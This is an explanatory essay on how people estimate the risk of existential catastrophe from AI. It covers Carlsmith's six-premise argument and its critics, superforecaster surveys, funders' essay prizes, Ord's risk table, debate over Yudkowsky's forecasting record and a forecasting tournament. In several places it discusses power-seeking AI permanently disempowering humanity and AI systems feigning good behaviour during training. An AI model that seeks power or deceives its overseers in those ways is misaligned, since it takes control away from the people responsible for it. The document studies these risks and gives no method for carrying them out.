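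The table is more useful for finding where people disagree. Thorstad's total is about 230,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, mostly because his estimates were 400 times lower for alignment difficulty and 80 times lower for disempowerment. He wanted a positive argument for the claim that planning systems tend to seek power, and he doubted that any loss of human power would be permanent. Among the reviewers other than Thorstad, Soares and the computer scientist, estimates varied most for timelines (10% to 90%) and high-impact failures (10% to 95%). Their estimates for alignment difficulty and disempowerment also varied by a factor of about five. They agreed much more closely on incentives and on whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

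Reviewers with opposite views can reach similar totals. Wallace and the software engineer both ended at 2%. Wallace thought the systems in question would probably not exist by 2070, but put the risk at about 17% if they did. The engineer was 90% sure they would exist and put the risk at 2.5% if they did. If both learned that such systems had arrived, Wallace's estimate would be seven times the engineer's. Aschenbrenner gave the same answers as Carlsmith to three of the six questions, but his total was a tenth of Carlsmith's.

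### Do six steps make the answer too low?

Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that 5% was much too low, and that the method was part of the reason. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argued that people try to look reasonably uncertain about every step, which pulls each answer towards 50%. Multiplying *n* such answers gives about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Three steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it reflected the number of steps more than the risk from AI. He called this the "multi-stage fallacy".

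Multiplying is valid if each probability really is conditional on the earlier steps. The trouble is that people find such conditions hard to imagine. Take an invented case in which there is an even chance that governments and companies will handle AI incompetently. If they do, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening, and if they don't, each has a 10% chance. Before anything has happened, every step looks like the toss of a coin, so a careless forecaster multiplies six halves and gets 1.6%. The right answer is

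$$0.5 \times 0.9^6 + 0.5 \times 0.1^6 \approx 0.27$$

The careless forecaster forgot that each step that happens is evidence of incompetence, which makes the next step more likely. The correct conditional probabilities are 50%, 82% and 89% for the first three steps and about 90% for each of the next three, which multiply to 27%.

Carlsmith had expected this objection. An appendix to the report recasts the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and still reaches about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions. He also offered versions that framed the premises in terms of humanity surviving. Soares replied that these changed nothing, because they still let humanity survive if any single premise failed. Soares sketched a reverse argument, in which survival requires at least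 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. Someone who gives these modest probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gets only a 22.5% chance of survival.

In his inline replies, Carlsmith said that some arguments do have many independent parts. For example, a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should be split into parts and their probabilities multiplied. The skill is in dividing an argument where its real uncertainties are, and in making any shared cause, such as incompetent governments, a separate premise. He thought his argument needed at least three steps: AI arrives, making it safe is hard, and people fail to do so. The survival argument works only if humanity needs all three conditions, and he saw some chance of surviving without them. But he agreed that the later premises might be more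 closely linked than his numbers implied, and said he had been thinking about revising the fifth.

Soares tested how much the report's structure affected his own estimate. He got 77% from three premises and 69% from quick answers to all six, so the extra premises lowered his estimate by eight points. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, though he gave 65% overall, and some of that gap may come from catastrophes that could happen even if one of the premises were false. Effects of this size are worth correcting, but they are small compared with the difference between 5% and 77%, most of which comes from beliefs about AI and about how people would respond to it.

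### Superforecasters on the same premises

Good Judgment, the forecasting company that grew out of the tournament-winning project, later asked 21 superforecasters how likely the six premises were. They first answered alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform where others joined them, and gave final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reported their median for all six premises together as 1%.

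They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises: 80% for timelines, 90% for incentives and 58% for alignment difficulty. They gave much lower probabilities to the last three: 25% for high-impact failures, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe. Multiplying the first four figures gives a 10% chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, against 13.5% on Carlsmith's numbers. The two estimates of a first disaster are therefore close, but Carlsmith thought it eight times as likely that such a disaster would grow into a permanent loss of human control. Samotsvety and Scoblic had disagreed about a similar question, whether anyone could stop a nuclear war once it had begun.

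Soares and Carlsmith had disagreed about whether a smaller AI disaster would prompt governments to act. Soares pointed to the coronavirus, which did ten trillion dollars of damage and which he thought would not even lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. He also thought an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage could probably kill everyone, so a disaster that served only as a warning was unlikely. Carlsmith found the virus example fairly compelling, but noted how strongly countries had reacted to much smaller nuclear accidents such as Three Mile Island. He thought a rogue AI that killed 50 million people would bring research bans and threats of war against anyone who carried on. These examples don't settle the disagreement, because neither the virus nor a nuclear accident is an opponent that plans.

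The superforecasters' survey also asked about the multi-stage fallacy. Their median answers on the six premises multiply to only 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for the whole chain. The gap appears to support Soares strongly, though part of it may come from pooling the answers, since the median on each premise can come from a different person. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, if human-level AI arrives by 2070. That figure is hard to compare with the 1% because the question had a later deadline and broader wording.

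### Did the criticism move Carlsmith?

Seven of the ten reviewers in the original table had totals below 5%, and the median of the ten was 2%. Five months later Carlsmith doubled his estimate. If the reviews were the cause, the more pessimistic reviewers must have persuaded him. His exchange with Soares suggests one way this could have happened, since raising the fifth premise from 40% to 80% and leaving the rest alone would give 10.3%. But other evidence about AI may have changed his mind that winter, and the note doesn't give the reason. He could have explained the change easily by publishing new numbers for his six premises, which would have shown which ones he had revised.

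Carlsmith explained himself much better when the superforecasters disagreed with him. He had moved "somewhat" towards them, but their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he did not know how far to trust their record on questions decades away. He already knew that many thoughtful people rated the risk lower than he did, and he regarded the sixth premise as largely a matter of ethics, where forecasting skill counts for less. But he accepted that since higher numbers from them would have made him more confident, lower ones had to make him less so. The post gives no new total, so readers can't tell how far he moved.

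Carlsmith handled the data carefully. He edited a few entries in the public spreadsheet after discussing them with Good Judgment, and he listed the changes, as an author who edits his critics' numbers needs to do. In one case, he replaced a forecaster's repeated "0.01%" with answers that better matched the written review.

### The Future Fund's prize

The superforecaster project began at the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. On 23 September 2022 the fund also offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about AI. Nick Beckstead (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, wrote that the fund's spending on AI depended on difficult judgements that outsiders had not examined enough. He thought it possible that the whole concern about AI was "a misguided sideshow". He published three of his own probabilities, which his colleagues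 did not necessarily share, and the values an entrant would have to move them to.

| Question | Beckstead's probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if human-level AI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| Human-level AI by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| Human-level AI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

An entry would earn $500,000 for reaching a threshold, and $1.5 million for moving either of the first two probabilities below 3% or above 75%. The fund also promised at least $50,000 each to the three most informative entries, and $200,000 for a work that became the standard statement or the standard critique of its position. Entrants might well doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit a mistake, so a panel of superforecasters would independently read some entries and could secure prizes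 for entrants the fund had passed over.

Publishing the numbers in advance was good practice, because critics then knew which estimates they had to change. The thresholds were more troublesome, because an essay that lowered Beckstead's estimate from 15% to 8% would miss the $500,000 prize for lowering it to 7%, though it could still win a smaller one. A commenter pointed out that someone with evidence on both sides would do better to submit only the evidence for one side, and wanted payment in proportion to the change. Another replied that moving an estimate a tenth of the way to a threshold is worth only about a hundredth as much to a funder as reaching it, because small changes in belief seldom alter a grant.

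Other commenters could not tell what Beckstead's estimates were based on. He replied that Carlsmith's probabilities seemed reasonable to him, though the total was perhaps somewhat low, and that new numbers for those premises could change his view. He had found the existing reviews helpful to varying degrees, but none would have won a large prize. He did not explain in that reply why they fell short, which would-be critics needed to know.

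FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, before anyone found out whether the prizes would work. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note saying that payment now seemed very unlikely. By then, entrants had spent up to seven weeks working in reliance on the promised prizes.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Later that month Open Philanthropy said it would run a smaller contest, partly so that this work would not be wasted. The contest accepted anything first published since the day of the Future Fund's announcement. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) set out the terms in March. Six prizes, worth $225,000 in total, would go to essays on the chance of human-level AI by 2043 or the chance of existential catastrophe if it arrived by 2070.

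An anonymous panel of staff would judge the essays. Its members' estimates ran from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. Two-thirds of the marks were for considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and one-third for clarifying concepts. The contest set no thresholds. The Future Fund had refused to promise to read every entry it received, but these judges would consider all good-faith entries, so an unknown writer was more likely to be read.

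The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named the six winners that September:

- $50,000 to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.
- $50,000 to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution gives no evidence that AI will suddenly outgrow its safety training.
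- $37,500 to David Wheaton, who put the chance that AI systems learn by default to feign good behaviour below 1%.
- $37,500 to Zach Freitas-Groff, who estimated the risk of an AI takeover from base rates.
- $25,000 to Michael Cohen, who argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe.
- $25,000 to Alex Bates, who pooled survey answers on the stages leading to an AI catastrophe.

Soares's objection came up again in response to Bates's essay. Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher, commented that the essay's main fault was treating the predictions at each stage as independent, and that Bates should have worked out each person's overall estimate before pooling them.

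Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its tournament on existential risk, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI. Open Philanthropy disclosed in the announcement that it had recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute nine months earlier.

A reader asked how far Open Philanthropy's views had shifted, since the winners suggested that it had become less worried. Schukraft answered that he would not interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton", that the organisation had no single view, and that a search for challenges to its position would naturally favour essays more sceptical than the judges. Another reader asked whether any entry had changed a particular judge's mind, and how. The announcement doesn't answer this, though it notes that the judges did not endorse every argument in the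 winning essays. thezvi, who had published a rebuttal of the essay on markets, complained that readers could not tell which points the judges had found useful and which they had rejected. Another commenter feared that people would defer to the winning essays because a prominent funder had picked them.

Thorstad, the reviewer with the lowest total, had asked in March for judges from outside Open Philanthropy. He said that a foundation offering a scientific prize would normally put at most one or two of its own people on the panel, and that a like-minded group judging attacks on its own beliefs would probably confirm those beliefs. Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink and admitted that staff might miss a good point made in an unfamiliar style. But he wanted entries to change the staff's thinking, and an outside judge would find it harder to tell whether they had.

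He was right that only the staff could report a change in their own beliefs, but that is a reason to publish the change. The organisers gave the judges' estimates before the contest but not after. If each judge had recorded an estimate before and after reading the finalists, outsiders could have seen how much the $225,000 contest had changed those estimates, even if the change was very small. Outside judges could separately have marked the essays for sound reasoning, as the Future Fund had planned to let superforecasters do. *AI 2027* later offered a small payment for each error, which is easier to judge fairly because an author can confirm a mistake without giving up the conclusion.

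## Estimates taken on trust: challenges to Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Few people who quote a probability of doom have worked through an argument like Carlsmith's. Most defer to someone they trust, and a newcomer has little choice, since checking every claim would take years.

Economists call the extreme case an information cascade. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question in turn, and each has studied it enough to be right two times in three. If they answered privately, the majority would almost never be wrong. Now let each person hear the earlier answers. The first two still give their own views. When those two agree, the third does best to go along with them whatever her own study suggests, because two opinions outweigh one, and so does everyone after her. When they disagree, their views cancel out and the next two people are in the same position. Two people agree on the right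 answer with probability 4/9 and on the wrong one with probability 1/9, so the chance that the group settles on the wrong answer is

$$\frac{1/9}{4/9 + 1/9} = \frac{1}{5}$$

Nobody in the group has reasoned badly, yet an outsider sees almost complete agreement that rests on two opinions.

In April 2022 Scott Alexander worried in Astral Codex Ten that something similar was happening with AI. Early that month Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and did more than almost anyone to develop the case for AI risk, had announced on LessWrong that AI would probably kill everyone fairly soon and that humanity should aim to "die with dignity". Around the same time, the median forecast on the site Metaculus for the arrival of "weakly general AI" dropped from the 2040s to 2033. Three impressive AI results had just appeared, which might explain the drop. But many Metaculus forecasters read LessWrong,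 and an earlier debate between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already moved forecasts on a related question by a few percent. Alexander thought that Yudkowsky's post contained little new about timing and that its effect came from its emotional framing. He admitted to being rather panicky himself, and could not tell whether the panic had moved the forecasts.

### Ord's one in six

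In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from each of several sources within the next 100 years. He had earlier helped write the formula that accounts for flaws in safety arguments.

| Source | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
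| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

Quoting only Ord's total of "one in six" omits its uncertainty, scope and assumptions. He meant his estimates as orders of magnitude and warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 1 in 90 to 1 in 10 for engineered pandemics. The estimates cover permanent collapse and inescapable tyranny as well as extinction. They also assume that people will make some effort to reduce the risks, and he thought the total would be nearer 1 in 3 if they carried on as usual.

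The rows add up to 19%, or about 18% if the risks are independent, and Ord rounded the total to avoid false precision. AI and engineered pandemics make up 70% of the sum. *Critical Review of The Precipice* focuses on the total because Ord uses it to support one of the book's main claims, that risk this century is unprecedented. If the estimates for AI and engineered pandemics are much too high, the claim loses most of that support.

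### Thorstad's demand for evidence

David Thorstad, who gave Carlsmith's argument the lowest overall probability of any reviewer, has challenged Ord and others in "Exaggerating the Risks", a long series on his blog Reflective Altruism. He started with climate change and found little in the large scientific literature to suggest that warming could end humanity this century. He then turned to engineered pandemics, for which Ord's estimate is more than 30 times higher and there is much less published evidence.

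Thorstad wanted a detailed account of how a pathogen could kill nearly everyone or leave the survivors unable to recover. Such a pathogen would have to spread easily, kill almost everyone it infected, defeat quarantine and medicine, and reach remote islands and research stations. He also wanted reasons to expect that someone able to make one would choose to release it. Ord had pointed to laboratory escapes, the Soviet weapons programme, experiments that made bird flu more transmissible, and the falling cost of the tools. Thorstad accepted these as evidence that a terrible outbreak is possible, but he did not think they came close to supporting Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for an existential catastrophe.

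He puts the burden of proof on the people who assert the high figure. In the interview *Evidence, Uncertainty, and Existential Risk*, he discusses the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and what he calls "regression to the inscrutable". He complains that concern has shifted from risks outsiders can check, such as asteroids, towards risks they can't.

People who defend high estimates point out, among other replies, that governments and sects have sought catastrophic biological weapons, so the motive is real. Aum Shinrikyo, the best-known of these sects, is evidence for both sides. It wanted mass death and had money and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed over Tokyo in 1993 came from a harmless vaccine strain.

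Critics and defenders also draw on different base rates. The deadliest terrorist attack killed about 3,000 people, while the Black Death killed an estimated 75 to 200 million. An engineered pandemic could begin like a terrorist attack and spread like the Black Death. Defenders add that critics sometimes estimate only the risk of extinction, which is narrower than Ord's category. But a commenter who made this point about one critic's much lower figure doubted that it explained much of the gap.

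Invented numbers can show where the disagreement probably lies if the risk is split into two steps: the chance of an attack, and the chance that an attack ends in existential catastrophe. Suppose there is a 1 in 3 chance this century that someone releases a pathogen built to kill as many people as possible. For Ord's 1 in 30 to be right, 1 in 10 such attacks would have to end in existential catastrophe. A sceptic who thinks only 1 in 10,000 would do so arrives at 1 in 30,000. Even if the sceptic became certain that the attack was coming, the risk would rise only to 1 in 10,000. Past attacks and laboratory accidents are mostly evidence about the first step. The two estimates differ because of the second step, on which history offers little evidence except that humanity has recovered from every plague so far.

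Thorstad is right that someone who publishes an estimate of 1 in 30 should give readers an argument for that step. But showing that the argument is missing does not establish 1 in 30,000, which also needs an argument. A reader who has neither argument should keep a wide range of estimates and give little weight to either number.

Ord returned to his estimates in a 2024 talk, "The Precipice Revisited". He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because the worst emissions paths had become less likely, and that the risk from nuclear war had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. For pandemics and AI, he described changes that raised the risk and others that lowered it. He gave no new table of estimates, so the one in six figure that people quote is his view from 2020. The talk dealt more with events since the book came out than with the step Thorstad had found unsupported.

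### Evidence too dangerous to publish

A biologist who knows of a plausible way to create a catastrophic pathogen should not post it on a forum. Researchers call such knowledge an information hazard. An argument that critics find missing might therefore exist but be impossible to share responsibly.

The same restriction applies to the critics' evidence. *Critical Review of The Precipice* lists obstacles that an attacker would have to overcome, which made one commenter uncomfortable because the list also discussed ways around them. A biologist may therefore have to withhold the best reasons to think the risk is low as well as the best reasons to think it is high, so outsiders can't assume that the secret evidence all points one way.

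A critic can still fairly ask an author to publish the definition of the catastrophe, the steps in the forecast and a probability for each step, since none of these helps an attacker. The author can also mark the steps that rely on withheld evidence and give a second estimate from public evidence alone. If the public estimate is 0.1% and the full one is 3%, readers know they are taking a factor of 30 on trust. Reviewers with the right expertise, including some whom the author did not choose, can examine the withheld evidence in private and publish their own probabilities.

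A critic who finds a dangerous detail should send it privately, and should not treat an author's refusal to name a pathogen as an admission that there isn't one. But an author who withholds the argument for an estimate can't complain when strangers don't adopt the estimate, especially when it is meant to direct other people's money.

### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky has set out his argument publicly, over hundreds of thousands of words. Few newcomers read them all, and Ben Garfinkel, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, thought that many were adopting Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom out of deference to him. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (June 2022), Garfinkel argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else smart who has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel himself put the risk this century in the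 low to middle single digits of a percent. To support his argument, he gave six examples from Yudkowsky's past.

1. In an essay last updated in about 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and expected it to destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first.
2. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
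3. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a few programmers with little computing power to find some deep insight, build an AI in a basement and see it rapidly transform or take over the world.
4. In the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, on arguments that Garfinkel thought had large gaps.
5. In the mid-2010s he relied on "coherence arguments", which reason from a theorem about rational choice to how advanced AI will behave, and which several researchers have since criticised.
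6. He had not, as far as Garfinkel knew, publicly taken this record into account.

Garfinkel inferred that Yudkowsky's record was at best "fairly mixed" and that Yudkowsky tended to express dramatic views with too much confidence. Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked, said there was about a 50% chance he would later want to correct something, and noted that Yudkowsky hadn't had time to review the post. He considered only the first two examples fairly clear misses.

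### Were the examples fair?

The most common objection concerned how the list's items were selected. One commenter compared the list to the findings of an investigator hired to uncover every bad thing done by a woman famous for her goodness. The investigator would find some, but readers could learn little from them without knowing how hard he looked and how many he would have found for anyone else.

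Bayes' rule makes this precise. Suppose a determined search would turn up six such examples for 90% of overconfident writers, but also for 60% of ordinary writers who make bold claims. Finding them multiplies the odds of overconfidence by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which takes a reader from 50% to 60%. If the critic had instead fixed a rule for choosing predictions in advance, and the same result would occur for 60% of the overconfident and 10% of the rest, the odds would rise sixfold, to 86%. (These percentages are invented, and nobody has run such a search on other writers.)

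Others objected that the evidence was old. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared the nanotechnology essay to a silly school essay and said he could find worse from any leading figure in effective altruism. Yudkowsky wrote most of the essay at about 17, and he has disowned his work from before 2003. Garfinkel answered that few teenagers decide that a technology will soon kill everyone and then help found an organisation to prevent it. He also thought the old prediction was strikingly similar to the new one. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, agreed that the predicted date was a real mistake but gave Yudkowsky credit for acting on his beliefs.

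One defender argued that humanity's survival can't count against someone who predicts doom, an argument similar to Tegmark and Bostrom's point about survivors. Another commenter asked readers to imagine being tied up beside a friend who is sure that a bomb has a 50% chance of exploding every minute. After twelve hours without an explosion, the friend's claim looks much worse. The defender conceded the point. The nanotechnology prediction can be judged without arguing from survival, since by 2010 engineers were plainly nowhere near building the machines. Still, the defender was right that a forecaster's record on doom can contain misses but never a hit. A fair check therefore has to include his other predictions.

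The 2008 debate caused the most disagreement. Garfinkel thought that Hanson's emphasis on computing power and data had held up better, though he noted that Hanson had praised a project that now looks like a dead end. The essayist Gwern Branwen thought the opposite, because a few dozen lines of general code, given enough computing power, had come to dominate whole fields of AI. Habryka cited Christiano as saying that Hanson's predictions looked especially bad. Christiano replied that he had said this only about Hanson's dates, and that Hanson had done better on how gradual and widespread progress would be. Habryka then edited his comment. Bensinger made the most useful concession, because it went against his own side. He thought Yudkowsky had probably underestimated how much computing power AI would need, and deserved to lose credit to people like Dario Amodei for not foreseeing the success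 of deep learning.

### Originality and calibration

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, thought Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. He argued that people who open up a new subject make mistakes that cautious people avoid by saying nothing, so "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought readers should discount the confidence and still take his ideas more seriously than almost anyone else's. Garfinkel replied that whether someone is an unusually original thinker is a separate question from whether their probabilities deserve unusual weight. Someone who in 2020 put the chance of nuclear war within five years at 50% might have seen something others missed and still have been badly calibrated.

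Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, explained why the exact figure matters to a funder. Preventing an extinction-level pandemic helps only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway, so if the chance of AI doom is *p*, the value of that work is proportional to 1 − *p*. At 50% the value halves, and at 99.99% it falls by a factor of 10,000. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky's estimate was 99.99%. Another participant guessed that his considered estimate was nearer 95%, and that the higher number assumed no "miracles". At 95% the value falls by a factor of 20, so the two estimates differ by a factor of 500 in the value they imply for pandemic work. The people debating how far to trust Yudkowsky were not sure which estimate he held.

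Ngo replied that nobody should copy the number that way. A reader might halve Yudkowsky's confidence in his key claims from 90% to 45%, give that view 30% weight, and give the other 70% to researchers who put the same claims at 10%.

$$0.3 \times 0.45 + 0.7 \times 0.10 \approx 0.2$$

With this method, heavy deference only doubles the 10%. The method is sensible for someone who follows it, but Garfinkel worried about newcomers who absorb the mood and the number together.

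It is hard to tell how much other people's agreement supports Yudkowsky's view. A commenter pointed out that Nate Soares, who came to the subject much later, held similar beliefs and gave a similar probability. Another replied that Soares's agreement was weak independent evidence, because someone who disagreed with Yudkowsky would have been unlikely to become director of MIRI.

### Replies from both sides

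Colleagues and other researchers gave the fullest answers, though Yudkowsky's earlier writing supplies part of a reply. Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him, and Yudkowsky has argued that humanity will lose if it waits for him to find every insight. He has also mocked the dates given by his younger self, whom he called "a certain teenaged futurist". Habryka read this as an admission of error. Garfinkel wanted Yudkowsky to go further and explain what the failed forecasts had taught him about forecasting, but said he might have missed such an explanation in so large a body of work.

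Garfinkel handled his own errors well. In reflections he posted among the comments, he admitted that he had not properly supported his main claim about how much to defer, and should either have defended it or offered the post only as some evidence about reliability. He called it a significant oversight not to have explained how he found the examples. He said he had read old papers and mailing lists out of historical interest, formed a poor impression of the record, and used the cases that came to mind. He said he would add caveats to the fifth example or drop it, because Shah and Habryka had shown him a more charitable reading. He still believed that people should discuss the records of influential thinkers in public.

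The discussion also confirmed the fear that a post about a person leads to arguments about people. Ngo thought that in practice the post just amounted to advice to take Yudkowsky less seriously. Moderators banned one participant for three months after a dispute about who had influenced whom turned hostile. Several commenters would have preferred a post on the arguments, and Garfinkel himself recommended Christiano's point-by-point response to Yudkowsky as more useful overall than his own post. But people without time to judge the arguments will still decide whom to believe, and it is better if they base that decision on evidence.

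### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. The public debate that followed was mostly about their reasoning, though it returned to a premise from Garfinkel's list.

The philosopher William MacAskill called the book disappointing. He objected to its analogy between training an AI and human evolution, and thought the authors treated any misalignment as catastrophic. He also thought they assumed a sudden jump in AI progress without saying so, and had hoped they would revise their views in light of recent AI research and earlier criticism. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, likewise argued that their conclusion depends on a rapid intelligence explosion, which they do too little to establish. If progress is gradual, researchers can learn from the failures of weaker systems.

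Bensinger replied to MacAskill, and Max Harms, also of MIRI, replied to Collier. Harms denied that the book's case depends on an intelligence explosion. The book argues that however smoothly AI improves, some system will be the first able to defeat humanity, and safety methods tested only on weaker systems must work on that one.

The older texts do not settle who is right about the premise. In a 2016 exchange that Garfinkel quotes, Yudkowsky listed "rapid capability gain and large capability differences" as a premise, then explained that either one, or a mixture, would be enough. That supports Harms's claim that speed was never essential. But as Garfinkel showed, many early presentations were mostly about a runaway explosion. A reader who was convinced by the explosion argument should lower her estimate if she now doubts it, unless the newer argument persuades her independently.

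Yudkowsky's track record is of limited help in judging his book with Soares. They claim to foresee the outcome but not the date or the path, so there is little to score along the way. Yudkowsky has also called naming particular years cognitively harmful. He does accept advance predictions as evidence. In a written conversation with Ngo in late 2021, he counted GPT-3, an early large language model, as some evidence for Amodei's view because Amodei seemed to have predicted something like it. Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky had made any such predictions between about 2008 and 2015.

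### When a record is relevant

A forecaster's record, like a critic's, matters only when readers have to take something on trust, such as a step they can't follow, evidence he has withheld, or an intuition he can't put into words. The record matters more if the earlier forecasts used similar methods on similar questions. But Yudkowsky's mistake about nanotechnology doesn't change how hard it would be to control a superintelligence on the first attempt.

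A fair check of someone's past statements selects them by a rule set before anyone looks at how they turned out. It quotes them with their dates and hedges. Habryka pointed out that Garfinkel's summary omitted Yudkowsky's description of his 2001 dates as only a guess. A fair check also counts both successes and failures, and judges them by the same standard. One of Yudkowsky's critics refused to credit his broad qualitative successes because they were not numerical forecasts, but then welcomed Garfinkel's list of broad qualitative failures.

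The check should also compare each prediction with what others expected at the time. In 1999 Yudkowsky gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humanity. He was wrong, but one commenter counted the prediction in his favour because almost everyone else then saw no chance of anything like that happening in the 2020s.

A forecaster's track record should leave out questions that are still open. Commenters under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argued at length over whether Yudkowsky had been too sure of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, until Christiano remarked that nothing had happened since that could be used to score him. By that test, Garfinkel's fourth and fifth examples are disagreements about arguments, and only the first two and the part of the third about computing power belong in Yudkowsky's record. Those are enough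 to justify discounting his stated confidence, but too few to show by how much.

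## Tournaments and adversarial collaborations between forecasters and experts

Garfinkel argued with Yudkowsky's defenders in a comment thread, where anyone could skip an awkward question and nobody had to say what would change their mind. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had proposed a more disciplined way to disagree, called adversarial collaboration. The forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* describes its aim as getting the two sides to reach a joint belief. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter form, often with a neutral umpire. Each side must show that it can describe the other's position without caricature, and both then agree in advance what evidence would change their minds.

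Scoblic's exchange with Samotsvety was a small early example. Josh Rosenberg, who edited Scoblic's critique, later worked on two much larger projects at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose researchers include Philip Tetlock.

### The tournament of 2022

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The experts included AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in teams that mixed the two, and finally after reading another team's reasoning.

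Nobody can collect a prize for correctly forecasting extinction, which might tempt people to forecast low. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers therefore awarded most of the prize money for arguments that persuaded other participants, forecasts of intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and guesses about what other participants would say.

The medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), a reader's comment on it, and the report by Rosenberg and colleagues. A catastrophe here is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

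| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

FRI reported that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. The ratios were nearly the same, with the experts' median for extinction 7.9 times the superforecasters' for AI and 7.4 times for nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered disease and nuclear weapons, so some of the gap may have little to do with AI. Critics have since used the gap as an argument against forecasting such risks at all.

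The superforecasters also disagreed with Ord about which risks are larger. They thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, whereas Ord thought engineered pandemics were 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. The experts were closer to Ord's social circle, since about 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Yet their estimate of the risk of extinction from nuclear war was more than five times Ord's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war, which also includes outcomes short of extinction.

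### Few minds changed

Few people changed their minds after months of debate, even among the most active participants and even though they could earn money by persuading others. Several participants blamed the format. One remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. The same person had about a dozen teammates, most of them anonymous. Another recalled many conversations in which both people learned something, but none in comment threads with replies hours or days apart, and had wanted to set up calls. A third suspected that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

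Participants also doubted that the best arguments had come up. Peter McCluskey, whom Rosenberg and colleagues quote, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. He also admitted that spending so much time on LessWrong had left him unprepared to meet intelligent people who thought recent AI was mostly hype. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Scott Alexander thought that even a clever person couldn't absorb the case for AI risk in a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions.

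### Predicting other people's predictions

Tetlock and his co-authors proposed a partial substitute for scoring rules in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). Reciprocal scoring grades people on how well they predict other forecasters' answers, which the organisers can check at once. If a forecaster has to guess the median answer of a group of careful people working separately, her best guess is the answer that careful reasoning supports. This gives her an incentive to reason carefully, even about the year 2100.

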